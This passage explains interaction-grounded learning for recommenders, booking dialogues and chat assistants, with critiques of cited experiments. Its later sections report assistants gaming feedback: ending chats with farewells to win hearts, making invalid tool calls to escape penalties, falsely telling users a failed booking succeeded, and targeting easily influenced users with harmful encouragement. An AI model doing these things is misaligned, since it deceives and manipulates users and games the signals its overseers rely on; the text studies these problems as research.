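To turn this into a rule, Maghakian and colleagues make two more assumptions. The first is that a user's reaction reveals the reward with certainty. If the user is indifferent (*r* = 0), only one term of the sum remains:

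P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = P(*r* = 0 | *x*, *a*) × P(*a* | *x*) / P(*r* = 0 | *x*)

The second is that each user is indifferent to more than half of what the system would show at random, so the denominator is more than 1/2. The numerator is at most P(*a* | *x*), so the expression is less than twice the prior. If the model gives the item a probability more than twice its prior, the user cannot have been indifferent, and the algorithm infers a strong reaction.

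Suppose the system picks at random from four stories, so each has a prior of 1/4 and the threshold is 1/2. One reader enjoys only the science story, taps a heart when they enjoy something and otherwise scrolls past. After a heart, the probability that the system showed the science story is 1, so the algorithm infers a strong reaction. After a scroll, the probability is 1/3 for each of the other three stories, so it infers indifference.

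Another reader also enjoys only the science story, but politely taps a heart on every other story and forgets to when absorbed in reading. A heart from this reader is equally likely to have followed any of the three other stories, while a missing heart indicates the science story. The same rule therefore counts a missing heart as the sign of a strong reaction.

A rare reaction is not necessarily a strong one. If someone occasionally taps the screen by accident, equally often after every story, each story still has a probability of 1/4 after such a tap.

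The assumption that users are mostly indifferent resolves the sign ambiguity, but the rule gives the wrong answer for users who are easy to please. If a reader enjoys three of the four stories, each of those three has a probability of 1/3 after a heart, so the algorithm infers indifference. A scroll points to the one story the reader does not care for, so the algorithm treats the scroll as a strong reaction.

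Noise can also make satisfaction harder to detect. Suppose the first reader clicks on the science story 80% of the time and on each of the others 20% of the time. After a click, the science story has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 57%, just above the threshold. If the click rate for the other stories rises to 30%, the probability falls to 47%, and clicks no longer count as strong reactions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues adapted the threshold to rewards that vary by chance.

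A recommender that works well shows people what they like, so strong reactions stop being rare. IGL-P corrects for this by weighting each record by 1 / (*K* × P(*a* | *x*)) when it trains the prediction model. With four items, a record of an item shown 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.36, and a record of one shown 10% of the time gets 2.5. The model then learns as if the system had shown every item equally often. After each reaction, IGL-P infers a reward, passes it to an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm, and updates the prediction model.

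### When the reaction reveals the item

The rule fails if the feedback identifies the item for some reason other than the reward. Suppose the four stories take one, two, three and four minutes to read, whether or not the reader enjoys them. The algorithm can then identify the story from the reading time with probability 1, so it infers a strong reaction to all four. Every story gets the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to favor any of them.

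A designer could notice this, because the algorithm should infer strong reactions to fewer than half of randomly chosen items. A less extreme case is harder to notice. If three stories take one minute to read and the other takes four, only the long story exceeds the threshold. The policy then shows it every time, even to readers who find it dull.

Recording more signals does not help. Suppose the logs also contain a heart on every story the reader enjoyed and on no others. In the case with four different reading times, time and heart together still identify every story, so every reaction still counts as strong. The designer would have to remove reading time from the feedback or correct it before using it.

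Nieman Lab (2018) describes one such correction. A researcher named Grinberg measured how far readers got as a percentage of an article's length instead of how far down the page they scrolled. This removes the most obvious effect of length, but some of the effect could remain, because readers may be more likely to finish a short article than a long one they enjoy just as much.

Clickbait causes the same problem, although Maghakian and colleagues use it as an argument for their method. Suppose a reader clicks on a misleading headline 90% of the time and on each of three others 5% of the time, and dislikes or ignores all four stories. The probability that a click was on the misleading story is 0.9 / 1.05 = 86%, so the algorithm infers a strong reaction. With only two reward states, it counts this as satisfaction. The reader's clicks depend on the headline as well as on how they feel about the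 story, which the independence assumption rules out.

The same objection applies to emoji. A reader who is glad to have seen both a joke and an obituary may react to the joke with a laughing face and to the obituary with a sad one. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, feedback can depend on content.

### Why two reward states were not enough

The first version of IGL-P had two reward states, so the algorithm treated every strong reaction as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues found in data from a working recommender that the algorithm sometimes maximised obviously negative signals. Users ignore most of what they see, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval. Suppose a reader sees ten stories, enjoys one, hates another and ignores the rest. A heart and a dislike each identify a single story, and both exceed the threshold of 0.2.

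The researchers therefore used three states: satisfied (1), indifferent (0) and dissatisfied (−1). The prediction model can detect strong reactions but can't distinguish positive ones from negative ones, so the designer has to name a signal, such as a dislike, that dissatisfied users sometimes give and satisfied users never do. A strong reaction with this signal gets a reward of −1/*α*, where *α* is the designer's estimate of how often dissatisfied users give the signal. Any other strong reaction gets a reward of 1.

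For example, suppose dissatisfied users press "dislike" 20% of the time and skip the item otherwise. If *α* is 0.2, a dislike earns −5 and a skip earns 1, so an item that the user hates earns 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average. An item they ignore earns 0, so the policy learns to avoid the hated item, even though most reactions to it earn a positive reward.

This correction is sensitive to *α*. If dissatisfied users press "dislike" only 10% of the time and the designer still uses 0.2, the average becomes 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and the policy prefers hated items to ignored ones. The designer cannot tell from the logs how many dissatisfied users stay silent, so they have to choose *α* some other way.

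### Simulations

Maghakian and colleagues first tested whether the method could learn from users with opposite habits. They used Covertype, a dataset for classifying types of forest, and had 100 simulated users respond to each of the algorithm's guesses with one of 100 words. Half the users used one set of 50 words for right guesses and the other set for wrong ones, and the other half did the reverse. The model correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

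Another simulation used likes, dislikes, clicks, skips and no response as feedback. The two-state version improved steadily when users were either satisfied or not. When some were indifferent and others actively dissatisfied, it switched back and forth between pursuing satisfaction and pursuing dissatisfaction. The three-state version converged quickly and never pursued dissatisfaction, even though dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time. When dislikes were made rarer, it still learned, but more slowly.

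The researchers also simulated news recommendation using Facebook posts from May to November 2016 by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. They treated each outlet's readers as one type of user. From each post's reaction counts, they decided whether each type would have a positive, neutral or negative experience of it, and they hid those experiences from the algorithms. The three-state version treated the angry face as definitely negative. The researchers compared this version with two contextual bandits based on Facebook's formulas, one that maximised emoji reactions and one that maximised comments.

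The bandit that maximised emoji showed CBS and CNN readers posts they disliked, because these readers used many of the emoji to express dissatisfaction. The one that maximised comments worked well for CBS readers, but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and *The New York Times*. IGL-P performed consistently across all five groups.

This shows that fixed weights can serve some groups badly when groups express themselves differently. But the simulator generated each reaction from only the type of reader and the reward, so the independence assumption held by design. In real use, a reader may choose an angry face because a well-reported story about corruption made them angry at the politicians. The angry face would then come from a satisfied reader, which the three-state method does not allow.

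### The production test

According to Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction*, the production data covered millions of interactions with Windows Spotlight, a Microsoft product that recommends images. After each image, a user could click, like, dislike or do nothing. Because users had only four possible reactions, their feedback could not identify an image as precisely as reading time can identify an article.

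Maghakian and colleagues compared IGL-P with the existing recommender, a contextual bandit with a hand-built reward formula. In the table, 1 means the same amount of feedback as this baseline, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |
| Three states | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |

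The two-state version received 34% more dislikes than the baseline and 5% fewer likes, which fits its failure in the simulation. The three-state version did not differ significantly from the baseline on any measure, but its interval for dislikes includes both a 25% decrease and a 27% increase.

A separate comparison, from different dates, involved a bandit that maximised clicks.

| Policy | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
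|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state IGL-P | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) | 0.92 (0.89–0.96) |
| Maximising clicks | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) | 1.31 (1.23–1.35) |

Both rows of figures are probably relative to the hand-built baseline, as in the first table. If so, IGL-P received 8% fewer dislikes than the baseline and about 30% fewer than the policy that maximises clicks (0.92 / 1.31 = 0.70). The caption describes the figures as relative to the click-maximising policy, but that policy would then score exactly 1 on every measure, and it scores 1.31 for dislikes.

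The paper calls the three-state version "equivalent" to the hand-built baseline in the caption of its first table, but says in the discussion that it did better. Microsoft Research also says it did better, and AIhub reports fewer negative signals. The first table does not support these claims, since its central estimate for dislikes is 7% above the baseline. The second table would support them if its figures are relative to the baseline.

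Even matching the baseline is a useful result, because the baseline's formula was carefully tuned on about ten times as much historical data, according to the workshop paper by Maghakian and colleagues. However, neither comparison measured satisfaction itself. The only evidence of success was clicks, likes and dislikes, which the algorithm had also learned from. The workshop paper suggests judging such systems by longer-term outcomes whose meaning is obvious, such as whether people renew a subscription.

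### Feedback that depends on both the user and the item

Reading time can depend on the user, the item and the reward together, so it violates the assumptions of both action-inclusive and personalised IGL. Maghakian and colleagues state that the problem is intractable if feedback can depend on the user and the item in arbitrary ways. This agrees with the 2022 example by Xie and colleagues in which the feedback only repeats the context and the action. Maghakian and colleagues thought a restricted form of joint dependence might be tractable, and left this for later work.

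Later work has kept to restricted forms. Hu and colleagues limited joint dependence to a minority of their feedback pictures. Wang and colleagues' model of copying, like the position model in web search, splits feedback into two separate factors.

Another possible restriction is to compare only items that affect the feedback in the same way. Suppose a system shows four long stories and four short ones, and a reader spends four minutes on any long story and one minute on any short one. Among the long stories, reading time no longer identifies the item. If the reader enjoys one of them and taps a heart, that story's probability rises from 1/4 to 1, and the original rule works again. This restriction works only if each user is indifferent to most stories in every group. The system would again misread the reactions of someone who enjoys three of the four long stories.

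Zhang and colleagues' condition for booking dialogues is of this kind, because it compares only actions taken in the same state of the conversation. Earlier actions help determine that state and can influence the feedback through it.

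## Booking dialogues with feedback only at the end

A booking assistant may need to ask several questions before it can reserve anything, and the customer's reaction often comes only after the assistant's last message. The versions of interaction-grounded learning (IGL) described so far handle a single action followed immediately by feedback. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a version for several steps, building on their 2024 result for single decisions, which was the first theoretical guarantee for personalised IGL.

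Personalised IGL infers satisfaction from how well a user's reaction predicts the system's action, whereas action-inclusive IGL trains a decoder for each action. The equivalent here would be a decoder for each context, and there could be infinitely many contexts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, the published version of the 2024 paper.

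### Why a hard threshold is fragile

Suppose an assistant picks at random from five bookings. The best one satisfies 90% of customers, and each of the others satisfies 10%. (These numbers are invented.) A perfect prediction model would then give these probabilities:

| Customer | Probability that the system made the best booking | Probability of each other booking |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 69.2% | 7.7% |
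| Dissatisfied | 2.7% | 24.3% |

The designer must supply two limits in advance, the highest possible sum of the five satisfaction rates (here 1.3) and the lowest possible rate for the best booking (0.9). The sum must be less than half the number of bookings, so random bookings must usually fail. Dividing 0.9 by 1.3 gives a threshold of 69.2%. The algorithm records a reward of 1 if the model gives at least this probability to the booking the system made, and 0 otherwise.

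Satisfied customers who got the best booking are exactly on this threshold. A model trained on limited data might estimate 68% for them instead of 69.2%. The algorithm would then record 0 for all of them, and the best booking's average reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp. In this example, the recorded reward is 0 for estimated probabilities up to 48.1%, then rises linearly to 1 at 69.2%. An estimate of 68% now gives a reward of 0.94. The ramp is a Lipschitz function, so its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. An error of one percentage point in the estimate changes the reward by less than 0.05.

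The ramp also never overstates the reward if the probabilities are exact. After a dissatisfied reaction, no booking can have a probability above 27%, so the algorithm always records 0. After a satisfied reaction to one of the weaker bookings, the probability is only 7.7%, so the algorithm records 0 even though the customer was pleased. The weaker bookings therefore average 0 instead of 0.1, while the best one keeps its true average of 0.9 and still ranks first. A badly trained model could still overstate the reward.

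The researchers compared the two rules on handwritten digits. If the guess was right, the feedback was a picture of the digit after the true one. If it was wrong, the feedback was a picture of the digit before the true one. One algorithm guessed at random for 10,000 rounds and then stopped learning. The other guessed at random for 5,000 rounds and kept learning for another 55,000, choosing an option less often the further its estimated reward was below that of the best option. The table gives average accuracy over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

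| Algorithm | Hard threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Stops learning | 72.6% (1.5) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Keeps learning | 89.4% (4.0) | 90.3% (3.7) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the ramp's advantage as clear, but with four runs and this much variation it could be chance. The proof is the main support for the ramp. Continuing to learn made a much larger difference than the ramp did.

They proved that regret over *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to *T* to the power 2/3, apart from logarithmic factors. The 2021 algorithm achieved the same rate but needed a stricter assumption. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1 over the cube root of *T*, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The bound is larger when more options are acceptable, because it is then harder to infer from a satisfied reaction which one the system chose. With ten options, it is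 about five times as large when four would satisfy the user as when only one would.

### From one decision to several

In the 2026 version, the context *x* is the customer's request, and the state is what the system has observed of the dialogue so far. Each action, such as a question, leads to a new state. The reward depends only on the request, the final state and the final action, so a customer who gets the right table after six tedious questions counts as fully satisfied.

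The algorithm needs to take many random actions in the same final state to learn what reactions there mean, but some states are hard to reach. So for each possible final state, it first uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method, with an artificial reward for arriving there, to find a policy that reaches the state often. If even this policy rarely gets there, the algorithm ignores the state, since no policy could gain or lose much there.

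For each remaining state, the algorithm follows the policy that leads there and then takes a random final action. It records the request, action and feedback, and trains a model to predict the action from the request and feedback. The ramp converts these predictions into rewards.

The algorithm can then learn a policy for the whole dialogue. It counts how often each action leads from one state to another and estimates the reward of each final action from the decoded rewards. Before each new dialogue, it uses these estimates to choose a policy that favours promising actions but still tries the others.

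### States in which every action does equally well

Suppose the assistant has misunderstood which city the customer wants, and all five bookings it can now make are in the wrong city. Every booking fails, so the customer's reaction doesn't show which one the assistant made. Each booking has a 20% probability of being the one it made, whatever the customer writes. Zhang and colleagues call such states homogeneous.

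The algorithm identifies them by these nearly equal probabilities and records a fixed reward, *c*, that the designer chose. With the satisfaction rates from the earlier example, it records *c* when every probability is within 8.6 percentage points of 20%. It uses the ramp when at least one probability differs from 20% by 17.3 points or more, and blends the two rewards when the largest difference is between these two values.

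The value has to come from outside the data, because the data fit any value equally well. If everyone who reaches a certain state replies "OK", whichever booking they get, they might all be pleased or all be resigned. Reactions in other states can't show which, because the method allows the same words to mean different things in different states. But the system needs this information to decide whether to steer customers towards this state or towards one where the best booking satisfies 90% of customers.

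Zhang and colleagues suggest that such states are usually failures, as when an assistant can only reply "I don't know", so the designer can set *c* to 0. But a customer might be happy with any of the five restaurants on offer. Their reactions would also carry no information about the choice, and setting *c* to 0 would wrongly teach the system to avoid that state. The theory uses one value of *c* for all homogeneous states, so it cannot handle both cases.

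### The cost of reaching rare states

The regret bound for several steps grows in proportion to *T* to the power 3/4, where *T* is now the number of dialogues. The proof balances three losses. Let *N* be the number of random actions recorded in each final state, and let *ε* be the share of dialogues below which the algorithm ignores a state. Leaving out constants and the number of states:

- Collecting the records takes *N*/*ε* dialogues, because a state that occurs in a share *ε* of dialogues takes 1/*ε* dialogues to reach once.
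- Ignoring rarer states loses up to *T* × *ε*.
- Errors in the decoder lose about *T*/√*N*.

All three are equal when *N* is √*T* and *ε* is 1 over the fourth root of *T*. For a million dialogues, this means 1,000 records per state and a cut-off of about 3%. The loss is about 3% of the attainable reward, compared with 1% for single decisions. Halving the average loss takes 16 times as many dialogues, compared with eight times as many for single decisions.

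Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra dialogues to learning how to reach each state and collecting enough data there. Going by the terms in their proof, most of the dialogues go to collecting data, which takes more than 30,000 in this example. Learning to reach the states takes about 1/*ε*², or 1,000. They leave open whether a better algorithm could need fewer dialogues.

### A simulation with reversed signals

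The first experiment had three steps and five actions. At each of the first two steps, one action kept the process on a good path with probability 0.9, and the other four did so with probability 0.1. A process that left the good path could not return and ended with a reward of 0. At the third step, if the process was still on the good path, the same action earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the others did so with probability 0.1. The best policy therefore averages a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, while random actions average less than 0.02.

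The feedback was the reward itself for 70% of simulated users and its opposite for the other 30%. The algorithm was told which group each user belonged to, but not which group gave the opposite feedback. Its average reward approached 0.70 over 40,000 episodes. Preparation took at least another 21,000 episodes, including 10,000 for learning to reach the two final states.

The result shows that the method can infer what each group's signals mean from the outcomes of several steps. But finding the best policy in this simulation did not require that, because both groups wanted the same thing. A learner that ignored the groups and treated every signal as the true reward would receive an average signal of 0.3 + 0.4 × *v*, where *v* is the true success rate. Maximising that also maximises *v*, so with enough data this learner would reach 0.729. A simulation in which the groups preferred different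 actions would have been a harder test. The feedback also depended on the action only through the reward.

### Who wrote the booking feedback

The second experiment used about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings from two public collections. The restaurant dialogues come from *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016). A program generated most of them from 43 sentence patterns for the customer and 20 for the assistant, while one part of the collection comes from real conversations with booking software. Zhang and colleagues probably used the generated dialogues, because their instructions mention party size, which only the generated requests include.

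The film dialogues come from *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018). Two programs created an outline of each conversation, and crowdworkers rewrote it in natural language. There are only 768 film dialogues, so about four in five of the samples must be restaurant bookings.

Zhang and colleagues reduced each dialogue to two turns, in which the system chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings. The right question and booking came from the collections. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the others, including questions about parking or snacks that did not help with the booking. The model also simulated the customer and wrote the final feedback, so no person reacted to any of the bookings.

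To produce the feedback, the researchers told the model that the user was satisfied or not satisfied and asked for one or two sentences expressing this. The instructions printed in the paper's appendix do not include the dialogue. If the researchers used them as printed, the feedback could depend on the booking only through the reward, so the central assumption held by design. The feedback also could not depend on the customer, so the experiment did not test personalised feedback. The researchers also used a language model as the user in their 2024 experiment with chatbot answers, but there they gave it the question and the answer.

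The system made random choices for 500 requests to train the prediction model, then learned a policy on the other 3,200. Its average reward reached 0.95. Always making the right booking would earn 1, and booking at random would earn at most about 0.2.

This is a high score, but the regret guarantee does not cover the experiment. The state was the whole dialogue, so almost every state was new, and the researchers skipped the search for reachable states as computationally infeasible. The theory also assumes that an action's effect on the next state does not depend on the context, but here the customer's answer to a question depended on the original request.

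It is also unclear how much the system learned from the feedback. The prediction model started as the same language model that wrote the feedback, and such a model can already distinguish satisfied sentences from dissatisfied ones. The paper does not compare the method with simply asking the model whether the customer sounds pleased, which might work just as well for English text. IGL would be more useful for signals that nobody knows how to interpret.

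### When the reply mirrors the last message

The method assumes that, given the context, the final state and the reward, the feedback does not depend on the final action or the path to the final state. Zhang and colleagues argue that users react to the quality of the outcome, not to how the system achieved it. In a dialogue, however, the final action is a message that the customer reads.

Suppose a customer asks for a Thai dinner for six in London, the assistant asks about the price range, and the customer says "moderate". The assistant then picks at random from five confirmations, only one of which is right. Four, including the right one, are a single line. The fifth is long and full of warm thanks, but it is for a table for four instead of six. Customers who get the right table write "Thanks". Those who get a short, wrong confirmation write a flat "OK" and go elsewhere. Those who get the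 long one reply in the same style, with a courteous paragraph explaining the mistake.

Customers are equally dissatisfied with all four wrong bookings, but their replies vary with the tone and length of the message. A freely trained prediction model, like the language model in the booking experiment, would learn that a courteous paragraph always follows the long confirmation. It would give that action a probability of 100%, so the ramp would record a reward of 1, the same as for the right booking. The model in the theory is more restricted because it sorts replies into only two groups, but the data would still fit the courteous complaint as the sign of success at least as well as "Thanks".

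A little noise in the feedback would make the wrong booking score higher than the right one. If one in five customers with the right table also wrote only "OK", the right booking would average 0.8 and the long, wrong one would still average 1, so the system would book a table for four every time.

The path to the final state can also affect what the customer's feedback means. Suppose the state contains only the details the system has collected, such as "Thai, London, six, moderate". A customer who had to repeat them three times may write "OK" even when the booking is right, while one who had an easy conversation may write "OK" only when it is wrong. How the conversation went does not help predict the final action during training, because that action is random. But a decoder trained mostly on easy conversations will decode replies incorrectly if the policy later makes difficult conversations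 more common. Including the whole dialogue in the state removes this problem, but then the system rarely visits the same state twice.

A designer can reduce differences in tone and length by wording every confirmation the same way. The booking experiment came close, because the researchers told the language model to change one detail of the correct booking and keep the format. Real customers would still refer to that detail, because people in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, a habit Shah and colleagues wanted their crowdworkers to reproduce. For example, someone who gets a French restaurant instead of a Thai one will probably complain about the French restaurant.

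Such complaints reveal which booking the system made as reliably as thanks do. In the booking experiment, the researchers trained the prediction model by asking whether the feedback was "consistent with this final action". A complaint about French food is consistent with having booked a French restaurant, so the method would record it as a success.

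## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions and follow-up messages

Companies have also trained chat assistants on the reactions of real users. The context is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's next message, and the feedback is an emoji or whatever the user types next. An assistant can learn to send messages that get favorable feedback without being any better. It can also learn to change what users want, so that its messages really do please them.

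### Hearts and farewells

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chat assistant to attract heart reactions. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages, by holding a finger on the message and picking the emoji. This is a deliberate act, closer to giving a thumbs-up than to glancing at a message, although the researchers call the signal implicit.

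They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then trained the assistant by generating four answers to each prompt and making the highest-scoring one more likely. Two other reward models, based on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts across versions of the assistant. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

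| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

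People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The assistant therefore learned to end conversations that the user wanted to continue. In one example, it replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

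These farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. At the higher weight, about two more messages in every hundred contained "bye". If each got twice the usual number of hearts, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the assistant's more cheerful tone, since the length of its answers barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may well have enjoyed the new tone, but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training on hearts did little to reward accuracy.

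The reward model predicted hearts fairly well even after this training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The main weakness was that hearts are an imperfect measure of quality.

Han and colleagues preferred the lower weight, which reduced helpfulness less and produced no repetitive farewells. Adjusting the weight limits the problem but leaves the incentive in place. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which would allow a farewell to someone who is leaving but not to someone who has just arrived.

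A later Meta project relied less on such reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The researchers also trained models to predict users' reactions but used only two, one that predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up and one that predicted whether the user would reply within ten minutes. These two models helped select examples for fine-tuning, and the researchers call using them in reinforcement learning an open question.

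Relying on annotators did not prevent over-optimization. When Nie and colleagues tested version 12 on users' conversations, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. In the live test, however, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The model also used far more emoji than before. The team now treats a rate above 65% in the reward model's comparisons as a warning sign.

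Most of their other versions increased engagement, but engagement is also feedback that the assistant can influence. Rewarding continued conversation favours messages that make it hard for users to leave, just as rewarding heart reactions favours goodbyes.

### Reading approval from the next message

A user's reply contains more information than an emoji reaction. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2025) trained a model on what people said after each of its actions, without asking anyone for ratings. In the game they used, a person and the model see the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that people might describe as a bat or a man. The person knows which three to five are targets and describes them in writing, while the model selects and deselects shapes. The pair has 20 turns to select exactly the right set.

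After each round of games, a language model labels each action as positive or negative based on what the person wrote next. "Good" counts as positive, as does simply moving on to the next shape, while "try again" counts as negative. This decoder is the original version of the model being trained, which is bad at the game but can recognize approval in ordinary English. Using it also removes the sign ambiguity, because it already interprets "good" as usually meaning success.

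The researchers compared six versions of the method over three rounds and continued the best one for three more. That version learned only from actions labelled positive. It played about 330 games per round with crowdworkers, and its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7.

People's instructions became shorter in the early rounds, so part of the improvement could have come from players learning to work with the model. To test this, Chen and colleagues redeployed the initial model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, so the players' adaptation explains almost none of the gain. The decoder also remained accurate as people's language changed. In every round, human annotators judged that over 90% of the actions it labelled positive had received positive or neutral feedback.

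The model is unlikely to contaminate the player's feedback in this game. It can only select and deselect shapes, so it can't flatter the player or explain away a mistake, and the player can see whether each selection is right.

A chat assistant's wording influences the user's reply much more. If an answer ends with "Does that make sense?", many users will write "yes", and a decoder may count this as approval of the answer. Someone who receives a confident but false answer may thank the assistant and move on. A decoder that reads the whole conversation could allow for such effects, but researchers cannot determine from the logs how large they are.

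The assistant's wording also affects users' edits. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models Using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that an edited text is better than the assistant's draft, not that it is ideal. This is sensible because someone who corrects two sentences in the draft might have written something quite different from scratch.

A newer method, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), uses the user's reply to assess individual words in the assistant's answer. The model calculates how likely it would have been to write each word if it had already seen the reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer, and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them. This feedback is more precise than a single label for the whole answer, but if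 the assistant has misled the user, the reply will reflect the user's mistaken belief.

The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release an update every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code. But because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, the model also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

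Cursor had also been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for discarded examples. In both cases, the model's actions determined whether a failure produced negative feedback.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some users reward answers that harm them. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had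 already received safety training.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users with problems such as addiction wanted encouragement, and the assistant learned to give it. In the second, users wanted to book something, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of booking. In the third, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and the assistant learned to play down the risks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with extreme political views.

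In the therapy conversations, the researchers then varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the assistant learned to give it to those users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It identified them from profiles that described them as easily influenced. It also learned to use an arbitrary clue, targeting users who preferred red when the profiles differed only in whether the user preferred red or blue.

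In another test, the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% with users who did not. Personalised IGL is meant to serve users with different habits, but this experiment shows that an assistant can use the same kind of information to exploit them.

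The researchers tried two main remedies:

- **Safety data:** they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- **Filtering:** another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from making one, which the filter often missed.

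The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce harmful strategies when they are rewarded, even if they are rewarded with very few users. It does not show how common such behaviour would be with real users, because the researchers designed the simulations so that harmful behaviour could be rewarded. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice had a good experience in the short term.

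Some evidence suggests that real users reward potentially harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for potential to distort a person's beliefs, lead them to adopt values that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

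In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them. The study suggests that training on ratings could reinforce these conversations, but it does not show that such training caused them, because it is observational and mostly measures the potential for harm.

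### Why a perfect decoder is not enough

Users reacted to the assistant's goodbyes with hearts, which made hearts a less reliable feedback signal. A better decoder could in principle correct for this, but it could not correct for an assistant that changes the user.

Suppose smokers who want to quit ask an assistant whether it is too late. Honest advice pleases 50% of them. If the assistant instead tells them that smoking helps them cope, it persuades 80% that quitting is not worth the trouble, and they leave pleased. Before the conversation, only 10% would have wanted anyone to talk them out of quitting. (These numbers are invented.)

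A perfect decoder gives average rewards of 0.5 for the honest advice and 0.8 for the reassurance, so the policy learns to reassure. This can happen even when the feedback is an exact copy of each person's satisfaction and so meets every independence condition discussed so far. People really are satisfied, but the assistant achieved this by changing what they wanted.

To avoid this, the designer has to decide whether to satisfy the person as they were before the conversation, as they are afterwards, or perhaps as they will be a year later. The designer can't settle this from the feedback, because it only shows how people felt when they gave it.

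Influence can also be temporary or rest on a false belief. A traveller who is falsely told that their flight is booked is pleased until they reach the airport. Williams and colleagues call their results "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system using the approach it recommends might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them.

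### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to learn from people whom the system can influence. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the person how much they approve of the other. It uses the answer to update only the action it asked about.

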